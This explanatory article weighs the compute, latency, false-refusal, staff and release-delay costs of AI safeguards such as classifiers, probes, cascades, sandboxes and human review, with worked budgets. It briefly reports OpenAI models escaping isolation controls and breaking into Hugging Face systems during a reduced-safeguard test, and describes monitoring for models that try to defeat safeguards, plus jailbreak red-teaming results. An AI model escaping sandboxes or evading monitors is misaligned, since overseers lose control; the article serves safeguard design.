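# How much AI developers should spend on safeguards when compute and delay are costly

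## What safeguards are and what a developer pays for them

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a deployed AI system. Some safeguards change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that check what users type and what the model writes back, limits on who may use the product, and staff who review doubtful cases. Companies usually run several at once because each misses something. Every safeguard also has drawbacks, which can include using computing power, making users wait, blocking some people who meant no harm, taking up engineers' time, and sometimes keeping a finished product off the market.

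Two kinds of company have to decide how much to spend on safeguards. A provider develops a model and sells access to it. A deployer builds a product on a provider's model, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes further between firms that develop models and firms that host and run them, but the largest developers do both. A deployer gets the provider's safeguards with the model and can add its own.

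### The main safeguards

The first safeguard is safety training, in which developers use feedback from people or other AI models to teach a model not to answer harmful queries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes such training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) support this. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability, refused 91.5% of requests in a test built from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. That was up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

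The usual second layer is a classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that staff build one by sorting thousands of examples according to a written policy. The classifier infers the boundary from the examples without seeing the policy. It runs quickly and uses little compute, but staff must retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's alternative is a model that reads the policy along with the content and reasons about whether the policy permits it, so staff can change the rules by editing a document. This suits new kinds of harm and developers with few training examples. It also takes more compute and time per case, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

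An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it works through a request. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic found that the two catch partly different things, so the probe adds some protection as well as saving money.

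Sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and narrow permissions limit what a model can reach. They matter most for agents, which run code and use tools with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put untrusted code in stronger sandboxes, cut riskier work off from the internet and reduced standing privileges, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those changes concerned research systems, but a deployer makes the same kind of choice on a smaller scale when it decides whether its agent may delete files or only read them.

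A developer can also restrict who gets the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing defensive cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

The last safeguard is human review, in which people judge the cases that automated checks flag. In OpenAI's monitoring of its own research, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No firm could do that for every request, so human review depends on cheaper automated checks to reduce the number of cases people must judge.

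These safeguards differ in when the bill arrives. Some of it comes up front and some of it grows with use.

| Safeguard | Up-front cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Training and feedback, again for each new model | None in compute; some false refusals |
| Input and output classifiers | Labelled examples and training, again when the policy changes | One run of a separate model per check |
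| Activation probes | Training on one model's internal states | Almost nothing per request |
| Models that reason over a policy | Writing and testing the policy | A long, costly run for each case sent to them |
| Sandboxes and narrow permissions | Engineering, often substantial | Upkeep, and tasks the agent can no longer do |
| Restricted access | Setting up an application process | Vetting per customer; lost sales |
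| Human review | Hiring and training staff | Staff time per flagged case |

A provider that serves billions of requests can spread the cost of a year of engineering thinly across them, and has a strong incentive to pay engineers to lower the cost per request. A small deployer has few requests over which to spread engineering costs, and may do better renting a finished classifier at a higher price per call.

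One layer of safeguards can also hide weaknesses in another. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that versions with full production safeguards always refused a set of requests about evading screening, while an early version without the outer classifiers rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Testing only the finished product would have missed the weak layer, and a developer relying on such a test could easily have cut the classifier budget, believing that training alone was enough to make the model refuse.

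### The five costs

Compute is the easiest cost to state. It is usually measured as overhead, which is the safeguard's compute as a percentage of the compute used by the model it guards. Anthropic gives about 1% for its cascade and 23.7% for the classifiers the cascade replaced, while OpenAI estimates roughly 20% for its research monitoring.

Delay, or latency, is the time between a user's request and the answer. A check that must finish before the user sees anything adds its whole running time to the delay. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a separate classifier took 50–90 milliseconds in tests, while a probe that shared the guarded model's own computation took about 4. A developer can avoid the added delay by checking the answer after sending it, but will then stop some harm late.

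A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Developers can easily leave false refusals out of a budget because they don't receive a bill for them. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, its filters sent flagged queries to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both real threats and false alarms. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter piece written soon after the launch, called the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating. Safeguards can also lower the quality of a model's work. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Anthropic, in a footnote to the next version's results, attributed a loss of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of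 command-line work, to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

A false alarm hurts some customers more than others. If Astra's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue. If a deployer uses the model through the API, the interface that lets its software call the model directly, the task stops, possibly interrupting hours of an agent's work.

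The fourth cost is staff and engineering. Anthropic's tests of its cascade took more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to about $255,000, excluding the cost of building or repairing anything. Securing research systems is a bigger job. OpenAI wrote of "substantial engineering work" and of "great cost and delays", but didn't give a sum.

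Those delays lead to the fifth cost, postponed releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, forbids the release of a model above a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, the requirement starts during development. Under such a rule, a missing safeguard delays sales. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports, and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. For a company that earns much of its revenue from its newest model, a few weeks' delay could well cost more than running classifiers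 for a year.

A developer can often reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. Anthropic said in June that it had tuned Fable's filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". In other words, it accepted more false refusals to avoid a later launch. It then removed many of them through two months of engineering. Neither the original trade nor the later work would be visible from the compute bill alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing.

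### One request through a guarded product

Suppose a small company sells a study app for chemistry students, built on a large provider's model. A student asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. The question is sensible, but it shares some vocabulary with a request for help poisoning someone.

The provider and the app company spend much of the money before the student uses the app. The provider has paid for safety training, labelled examples and red-teaming, and has perhaps launched a month late. The app company has paid an engineer to connect the model and decide what it may access.

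The app's own filter first checks that the question concerns schoolwork. This takes a little compute and a fraction of a second, and the deployer bears both. The provider's model then starts to process the text while a probe reads the model's activations, which adds almost no compute or time. Most questions get no further checks, but this one mentions toxic gas, so the probe's score rises and the cascade sends the exchange to a larger classifier. The provider then has to pay for running a second model, and the student has to wait if the provider holds the answer back until the classifier returns a result.

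If the classifier clears the exchange, the student reads the answer without knowing it was checked. If the classifier flags it, the student gets a refusal or a weaker model's reply, and may cancel the subscription. The app company bears most of that loss, though it did not set the classifier's threshold. If the same account keeps raising flags, a slower model may reread its history and an employee may review it, which adds wages to the cost.

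### When another dollar is worth spending

A developer weighs these costs against the harm that safeguards prevent. Since nobody knows in advance whether an incident will happen, the natural measure of that harm is expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss if it happens. For example, a 10% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000.

Another dollar on safeguards is worth spending only while it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, however much the rest of the budget prevents. Early dollars tend to prevent a lot of loss because they buy the obvious protections, and later ones prevent less. In the invented example below, an incident would cost the developer $2 million and other people, who get no compensation, a further $3 million. "Spending" covers all five costs in dollars, including false refusals and lost sales.

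| Spending per year | Chance of an incident | Developer's expected loss | Spending plus developer's loss | Spending plus everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| $20,000 | 6% | $120,000 | $140,000 | $320,000 |
| $40,000 | 4% | $80,000 | **$120,000** | $240,000 |
| $60,000 | 3.2% | $64,000 | $124,000 | **$220,000** |
| $80,000 | 2.9% | $58,000 | $138,000 | $225,000 |

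The first $20,000 spent on safeguards prevents $80,000 of the developer's expected losses, and the next $20,000 prevents $40,000. A third $20,000 would prevent only $16,000, so a developer that considers only its own money stops at $40,000. Looking only at the total can hide this, because spending $80,000 prevents $142,000 of expected losses even though the second $40,000 prevents only $22,000.

In practice, the chance of an incident is the hard column to fill in. The Gordon–Loeb model, a standard tool of security economics, replaces that column with a smooth curve and uses the same logic to find where on the curve to stop spending.

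The $40,000 budget is the private optimum, meaning it minimises the developer's safeguard costs plus its own expected losses. The last column adds the $3 million loss that falls on other people, an external harm that economists call an externality. Counting it raises the best budget to $60,000, the social optimum. The extra $20,000 would leave the developer $4,000 worse off on balance but reduce other people's expected losses by $24,000. Even a careful, honest, well-informed developer would decline to spend it without a reason beyond its own finances, such as a law, a contract or a conscience.

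The right budget for the developer depends on what safeguards cost it and what incidents would cost it. Whether that budget is also enough for everyone else depends on how much of the harm falls on people who had no say in setting it.

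## Measuring the compute cost of a safeguard

A developer can measure a safeguard's compute overhead by running the same traffic with and without it and comparing the bills. The safeguard's yearly cost is the percentage overhead multiplied by the yearly inference bill without the safeguard. If that bill is $10 million, a safeguard with 20% overhead costs $2 million a year and one with 1% overhead costs $100,000.

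### From tokens to dollars

A deployer that rents its models can estimate overhead from a price list. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a vendor's price guide, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and gpt-6.1-terra at $1 and $5.

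Suppose the chemistry app runs on Sonnet, and a typical request has 2,000 tokens of input and gets a 500-token answer. Reading the request costs $0.004 and writing the answer costs $0.005, or $0.009 in all. The app then has gpt-6.1-terra check the request and answer against a 500-token policy. Reading those 3,000 tokens costs $0.003, and a one-word verdict adds almost nothing, so the overhead is 33%. If the checker writes 400 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the check costs $0.005 and the overhead rises to 56%.

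The percentage overhead depends as much on the guarded model as on the safeguard. If the app switched to Mistral Large 4, which Solvimon lists at $0.70 and $2.10, the same request would cost about a quarter of a cent. The short check would still cost $0.003, but its overhead would be 122%. Deployers should compare safeguards in dollars per request and use percentages only when the guarded model stays the same. Token prices can also mislead, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Solvimon estimates that recent Claude models produce roughly 30% more tokens for the same text.

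A provider that runs its own chips has no price list, but it could count arithmetic operations instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for an activation probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By this count, the probe adds almost no compute. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

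The overhead on a working server is a little higher than that. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that, like a probe, reads the protected model's internal state. Its developers ran three models with and without the guard on the same machines, alternating the order over four rounds, and compared how much text they produced per second. The simplest version of the guard at first reduced output by 2.4–3.7%, partly because the chips had to start many small operations and wait for data to move. The developers merged operations, removed some of the waiting and scored only some of the tokens, which cut the loss to 0.2–1.2%. A provider that budgets from operation counts alone would have missed most of this slowdown and the engineering time needed to reduce it.

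### When compute is scarce

The list price is a fair measure of cost only if the developer can buy more compute at that price. A provider with idle chips pays little more than the electricity for an extra check. When every chip is busy, the check displaces other work, and its real cost is the value of that work.

A hypothetical provider spends $12 million a year on chips that are always fully used. It adds a safeguard with 20% overhead to all its traffic, so $10 million worth of capacity now serves customers and $2 million worth runs the safeguard. If each dollar of capacity brings in $1.80 of sales, the provider loses $3.6 million of sales. It pays for the chips either way, so the safeguard costs $3.6 million, almost twice the $2 million price of the capacity it uses.

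Some compute prices already reflect scarcity. Solvimon lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.66 per million input tokens off-peak and $1.32 at peak. A deployer that checks finished conversations overnight would pay half as much as one that checks them at peak hours, though it would find any harm later. In a research lab, a safeguard may displace an experiment that has no market price, so the lab has to judge how much value it would lose by delaying the experiment a week.

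### What the published percentages measure

Developers have published several figures for the compute overhead of safeguards, but not all of them use the same baseline. The oldest comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. The improved version used 23.7% more compute than the model without classifiers.

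| Safeguard | Published overhead | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers, February 2025 | 23.7% | Compute of the unguarded model |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, October 2025 | Up to 16% | Total compute in some launches |
| Anthropic's probe-first cascade, January 2026 | About 1% | Compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| OpenAI's staged monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | The inference compute it monitors |
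| PGuard, November 2026 | 1.9% with images, 3.6% for text | Cost of serving the bare model |
| A second large guard, in PGuard's comparison | Up to 170% | Cost of serving the bare model |

OpenAI's 16% and 20% figures may be nearly equivalent. If "total compute" includes the safety reasoning, 16 of every 100 units go to safety and 84 to everything else, so safety reasoning adds about 19% to the other compute. The 16% was also a peak. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks in practice. A developer that multiplied its annual bill by the launch-month figure would probably budget too much.

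The 20% figure covers OpenAI's monitoring of its own research. Activation probes check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and its full sequence of actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages after the probes as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

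This monitoring covers only some of what OpenAI runs. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, when these involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, doesn't specify what the 20% is a percentage of, so a reader could easily take it for a fifth of the company's compute. If the monitored work made up 30% of a company's compute, 20% overhead on that work would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the 20% is an average even within research.

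PGuard reports the widest range of compute overheads. Running a large, separate guard model alongside the protected one raised total compute to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model. Earlier guards that read the model's internal state added 4–18%, and PGuard added 3.6% for text. PGuard matched the accuracy of a separate guard on these tests, with an F1 score of 0.848 on text against 0.840 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which has 8 billion parameters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a guard misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text. The 2.7 figure matters mainly to developers of small models, because many of the separate guards tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, close to the size of the smallest protected models. A guard that size would add a far smaller percentage to the compute of a model many times larger.

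### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic's first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Later testing found weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues describe three successive designs that Anthropic built in response. The second and third designs also show how a developer can use less compute without giving up protection.

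The original design used one model to check prompts and a smaller one to check answers. Its first replacement, an exchange classifier, used a single model to check each answer together with its prompt. This caught more, but compute rose by half because the larger of the two old models now had to process the answers as well. In the next design, a cascade, a model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and passed on about a tenth. The final design used an activation probe for the screening instead. The main classifier then processed about 5.5% of traffic, and the system combined the two scores to reach a decision.

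Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The last column of the table is based on the original design costing 23.7% of a $10 million inference bill.

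| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused | Cost on a $10 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | $2,370,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | $3,560,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | $660,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | $83,000 |

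The bottom row is 0.8% of the inference bill, close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.0 traffic. The match is only approximate because Anthropic took its measurements on different guarded models.

The evidence that Anthropic cut compute by more than 96% is solid, but the estimate that the system became nearly four times harder to break rests on very few vulnerabilities. The original design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, the two-stage cascade had 5 in 569,000, and the final design had 1 in 198,000. One more discovery would have doubled the final design's rate to about 0.010 per thousand attempts, making it the worst of the three new designs instead of the best. Together, the new designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. That is reasonable evidence that they are harder to break than the original,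 but not enough to rank them against each other.

Anthropic also changed the tests, replacing four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades and raising its maximum reward to $35,000. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. A buyer can safely conclude that the design using the least compute resisted jailbreaks about as well as the others. That is enough to justify choosing it, because it uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

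### The cost of a cascade

The saving from a cascade follows from a short formula. Let c1 be the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of requests that the first passes on. Out of 1,000 requests, all 1,000 get the first check and 1,000 × p also get the second. The average cost per request is therefore

c = c1 + p × c2

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first check uses about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first check accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of that. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share.

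The formula predicts that using the cascade instead of the second classifier alone should cut compute by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.433, or 2.3. The full reduction from the exchange classifier was a factor of 5.4, and Anthropic attributes about a factor of 3 to its updated classifier alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the formula predicts from the paper's rounded inputs. Newer models and better serving software contributed more to the reduction than the two-stage arrangement did, so a developer that copies the arrangement but runs it on old models should expect a smaller reduction.

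A cascade saves money when c1 + p × c2 is less than c2, or equivalently when c1 ÷ c2 is less than 1 − p. If the first check costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as the first check passes on fewer than two-thirds of requests. This condition is easy to meet, so a cascade is usually cheaper than sending every request to the costly check.

Once the cascade is running, the place to look for further savings is the larger term in the formula. In the two-stage version, the first check used 77% of the compute, so even a perfect filter that passed on nothing would have saved only the other 23%. Anthropic needed a first check that used less compute, and the probe reduced c1 almost to zero, leaving a total of about 5.5% of c2. If the updated classifier alone uses 50 on the table's scale, a third of the exchange classifier's 150, the formula gives 2.8, compared with the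 reported 3.5.

With c1 near zero, the cost depends almost entirely on p. Doubling p from 10% to 20% would have raised the old cascade's cost by 23%, but it doubles the new one's. The share p could rise if many users suddenly start sending suspicious requests, or if a developer lowers the probe's threshold to catch more harm. On Anthropic's test set, a probe-first cascade could protect better than the main classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. In production, it passed on 5.5% of traffic, so it used about an eighteenth of the compute. A budget should therefore use the share passed on in production, with some room for weeks when that share is higher.

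The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI's research monitoring has a much higher compute overhead than Anthropic's classifiers, although both begin with probes. If the probes use almost no compute, a 20% overhead could come from investigators that examine a fifth of the work and use as much compute as the work they examine, or from investigators that examine a twentieth and use four times as much. Either is plausible, because an investigator may have to follow an agent's work over many steps, while Anthropic's classifier judges a conversation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind also settled on a probe followed by a larger model, to catch requests for help with hacking.

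The second check in a cascade examines only what the first check flags, so it cannot catch harm that the first one misses. The cost formula leaves out this weakness. When PGuard's developers added a second model that reasons about flagged answers, it helped only by clearing false alarms and caught no additional harm. A developer that wants to catch more harm has to pass more answers to the second check, which raises p and uses more compute.

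### The price of a false refusal

A developer can price false refusals as it prices compute, by multiplying their number by the value of a lost conversation. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38% of traffic, while the probe-first cascade refused 0.05%. That is 3,300 fewer refusals per million conversations.

The value of a lost conversation is harder to estimate. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has 60 conversations, making each worth about 33 cents. Refunding 3,300 refused conversations would cost about $1,100. But some users may also cancel. If one refusal in 100 loses a subscription worth $240 a year, each refusal costs another $2.40 on average, which brings the total to about $9,000.

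If a conversation uses two cents of model compute, a million of them cost $20,000, and cutting overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves $4,540. That saving is worth about four times as much as the drop in refusals if no refused users cancel, but half as much if one cancels for every 100 refusals. The two are equal when a lost conversation costs about $1.38. A developer that doesn't know how often refused users cancel can't tell which of the two problems its engineers should work on.

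The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the original classifiers on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. If we start from that figure, the new system prevents only about 230 refusals per million queries, worth roughly $630 at the higher price instead of $9,000. The 0.073% is probably the better starting point, because it comes from the same comparison as the other designs. These rates count every refused query, including any that should have been refused, so they are upper limits on false refusals.

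The final design refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade it replaced, 0.050% against 0.036%. That adds 140 refusals per million, which cost about $380 at $2.73 each. The developer saves about $1,150 of compute, again assuming two cents per conversation. On these numbers, the change saves money overall for a consumer chatbot. It would lose money if a lost conversation cost more than about $8, as it easily could for a business whose agent loses an afternoon's work.

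Safeguards on newer models can interrupt a much larger share of sessions. Fable's launch filters switched under 5% of sessions to a weaker model, which could be as many as 50,000 per million. A weaker answer is better for the user than none, but if each switch cost even ten cents in lost goodwill, the total could reach $5,000 per million sessions, more than the first classifiers' whole compute bill in the example above.

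PGuard's refusals of harmless queries could cost far more than its compute. Its 3.6% overhead would cost $720 per million conversations in the same example. In tests on harmless text, its versions blocked 0.2–0.6% of queries from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 7–10% of those from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Even the lowest of those rates, 0.24%, would mean 2,400 refusals per million, costing about $6,600 at $2.73 each, or nine times the compute bill. PGuard looks for 29 kinds of harm while Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with certain weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better built. A deployer can also reduce refusals by switching off categories it doesn't need or raising their thresholds.

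Developers can also reduce false refusals by using more compute to review only the flagged answers. On the Alpaca conversations, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the model's answers. After the second model reviewed them, the share blocked fell to 0.056%. This prevented about 1,590 refusals per million answers, worth $4,300 at the price above. Even if each review cost ten times as much as the original answer, it would add only about 2%, or $430, to the inference bill.

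## How delay decides which safeguards are used

A check that uses little compute can still be too slow to use. The delay it adds depends on how long it takes and whether anyone has to wait for it. A developer can sometimes remove the delay by running the check at a point where no one has to wait, but this also changes which harms the check can stop.

### Where a check can sit

| Where the check sits | What the user waits for | What can get past before the check stops it |
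|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | One check of the prompt | Harm that shows only in the answer |
| Alongside the model, with text shown as it is written | Almost nothing | The words shown while the check runs |
| Between chunks of the answer | A check of each chunk, unless the model keeps writing meanwhile | Earlier chunks that looked harmless alone |
| After the whole answer, before the user sees it | The full answer, then one check | Only what the check misses |
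| After the event | Nothing | The whole answer or action |

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word soon after the model writes it. If a developer's guard (a model that checks another model's text) needs the full answer, the developer has to either hold the answer back until the check finishes or show it immediately and risk users reading something harmful in the meantime (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*).

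A very fast guard makes that period short. Kavumba and colleagues timed guards that judge the answer after every token, and each decision took 2.4–9.5 milliseconds, less time than Llama 3 8B, a small open model, needed to write its next token. Of 813 harmful answers, their largest guard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%.

In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guard checks the model's answer in chunks that end at a punctuation mark and average about ten tokens. The product holds each chunk until the guard clears it, while the model writes the next one.

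### Working out the delay

Yu and colleagues give a formula for the total time under each of three designs. N is the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the model's writing speed in tokens per second, and D the time one check takes. Without any check, the answer takes N/v seconds.

Check the finished answer: T = N/v + D

Stop at every chunk: T = N/v + M × D

Check each chunk while the model writes the next: T = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

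Δ is the extra time a check takes after the model has finished the next chunk. If each check finishes before the model finishes the next chunk, Δ is zero and the user waits only for the final check, which runs after the writing has ended.

The average answer in their test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and their guard took 36 milliseconds per check. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 3.2 seconds to write such an answer, or 0.2 seconds per chunk. The table compares that guard with one that takes 10 seconds, ignoring the time the model spends reading the prompt.

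| Design | Delay added by a 36 ms guard | First words appear after | Delay added by a 10 s guard | First words appear after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer | 36 ms | 3.24 s | 10 s | 13.2 s |
| Stop at every chunk | 576 ms | 0.24 s | 160 s | 10.2 s |
| Check while the model writes | 36 ms | 0.24 s | 157 s | 10.2 s |

With the fast guard, the best design is to overlap checking with writing. The answer finishes as early as it would with a single check at the end, and the user starts reading three seconds sooner. With the slow guard, only 0.2 seconds of each ten-second check overlaps with writing, so the user waits more than two and a half minutes for an answer that the model wrote in three seconds.

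Better hardware would reduce the slow guard's delay, but not by enough. If each check took one second instead of ten, the three designs would add 1, 16 and 13 seconds. A provider could also run many copies of the slow guard to check several chunks in parallel. The last chunk would then clear after 13.2 seconds, but the user would still wait ten seconds for the first words.

A guard can check every chunk of every answer only if it takes less time than the model needs to write a chunk, which is 200 milliseconds here. A guard that takes one second could still check each finished answer, if the product can do without streaming. A guard that takes ten seconds is too slow to run on every chat request before the user gets the answer. It can be used only on the few requests that a faster check has flagged, or to review answers after users have received them.

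Guards have less time to check each chunk as models get faster. At 320 tokens a second, a model writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, so even the 36-millisecond guard falls behind, and Yu and colleagues estimate the added delay at about 100 milliseconds. They calculated these delays by replaying stored answers, so delays could be longer on a busy server.

Overlapping hides the delay of the checks but doesn't reduce their compute. The guard runs 16 times per answer instead of once. Each time, it judges everything written so far, so unless the server saves its earlier work, it reads a total of 1,360 answer tokens instead of 160. Each extra check can also raise a false alarm. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers at some point before they ended.

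### Fast guards and slow ones

A guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can realistically take ten seconds. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) timed one with 3 billion parameters, which generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds on a single graphics card. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and took 67.6 milliseconds to produce a score without generating any text.

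The faster guard was about as accurate as the reasoning guard. Its F1 score was 77.3 against 76.6 for judging answers, and 75.9 against 78.7 for judging prompts. Most of the gap on prompts came from images, and Na suspects the cause is how both guards process them.

Na also ran ResponseGuard on answers one sentence at a time, with a threshold chosen to catch harm early. It interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. The false refusal rate would probably be lower in a real product, because harmless answers in safety benchmarks are often harder to judge than everyday ones. Even so, a developer that wants to check every sentence should measure false refusals over whole answers, because a small rate for one check can add up to a large one over sixteen.

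That comparison can't show whether reasoning itself makes a guard more accurate, because the two guards were built on different models. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this directly by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter model in two ways, using the same 127,465 labelled conversations and the same training schedule. One version learned to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Na trained each version three times. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

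Na found a likely explanation by having a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning for the same inputs. The verdict changed in only about 5% of cases, which suggests that the guard's verdict was usually fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that scored 82.9 using about a hundredth of the compute of a reasoning guard.

When Na allowed only 1% of harmless text to be flagged, which is closer to how a commercial product has to run, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful text and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores were nearly all close to zero or one, which left little room to adjust its threshold.

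For ordinary moderation, a developer gains little by making users wait for a small guard model to reason. This may not hold for large models that work through a long policy, because Na tested guards with 1 to 3 billion parameters on benchmarks where the harm is usually plain from the text.

### A latency budget at Uber

Companies often set a latency budget, the most delay a check may add. They usually state it for a percentage of calls, because an average can hide a few very slow ones. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, once on the user's request and once on the agent's reply. The budget was under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls to the guard.

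They compared several open models for the job, including these three.

| Model | Median delay | Harmless requests approved | Attacks wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The fastest of the three models blocked so many legitimate requests that it was useless. The slowest let through half as many attacks as the one Uber chose, but it exceeded the latency budget and refused slightly more harmless requests. Uber in effect accepted 8 more successful attacks per 100 attempts in this test, partly to save 55 milliseconds. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm a successful attack does, which a latency budget doesn't take into account.

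Pal and colleagues also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs, but the network and the providers' servers added too much delay to meet the target consistently. A small deployer that would save money by renting a guard model may have to run its own if it sets a delay limit this tight.

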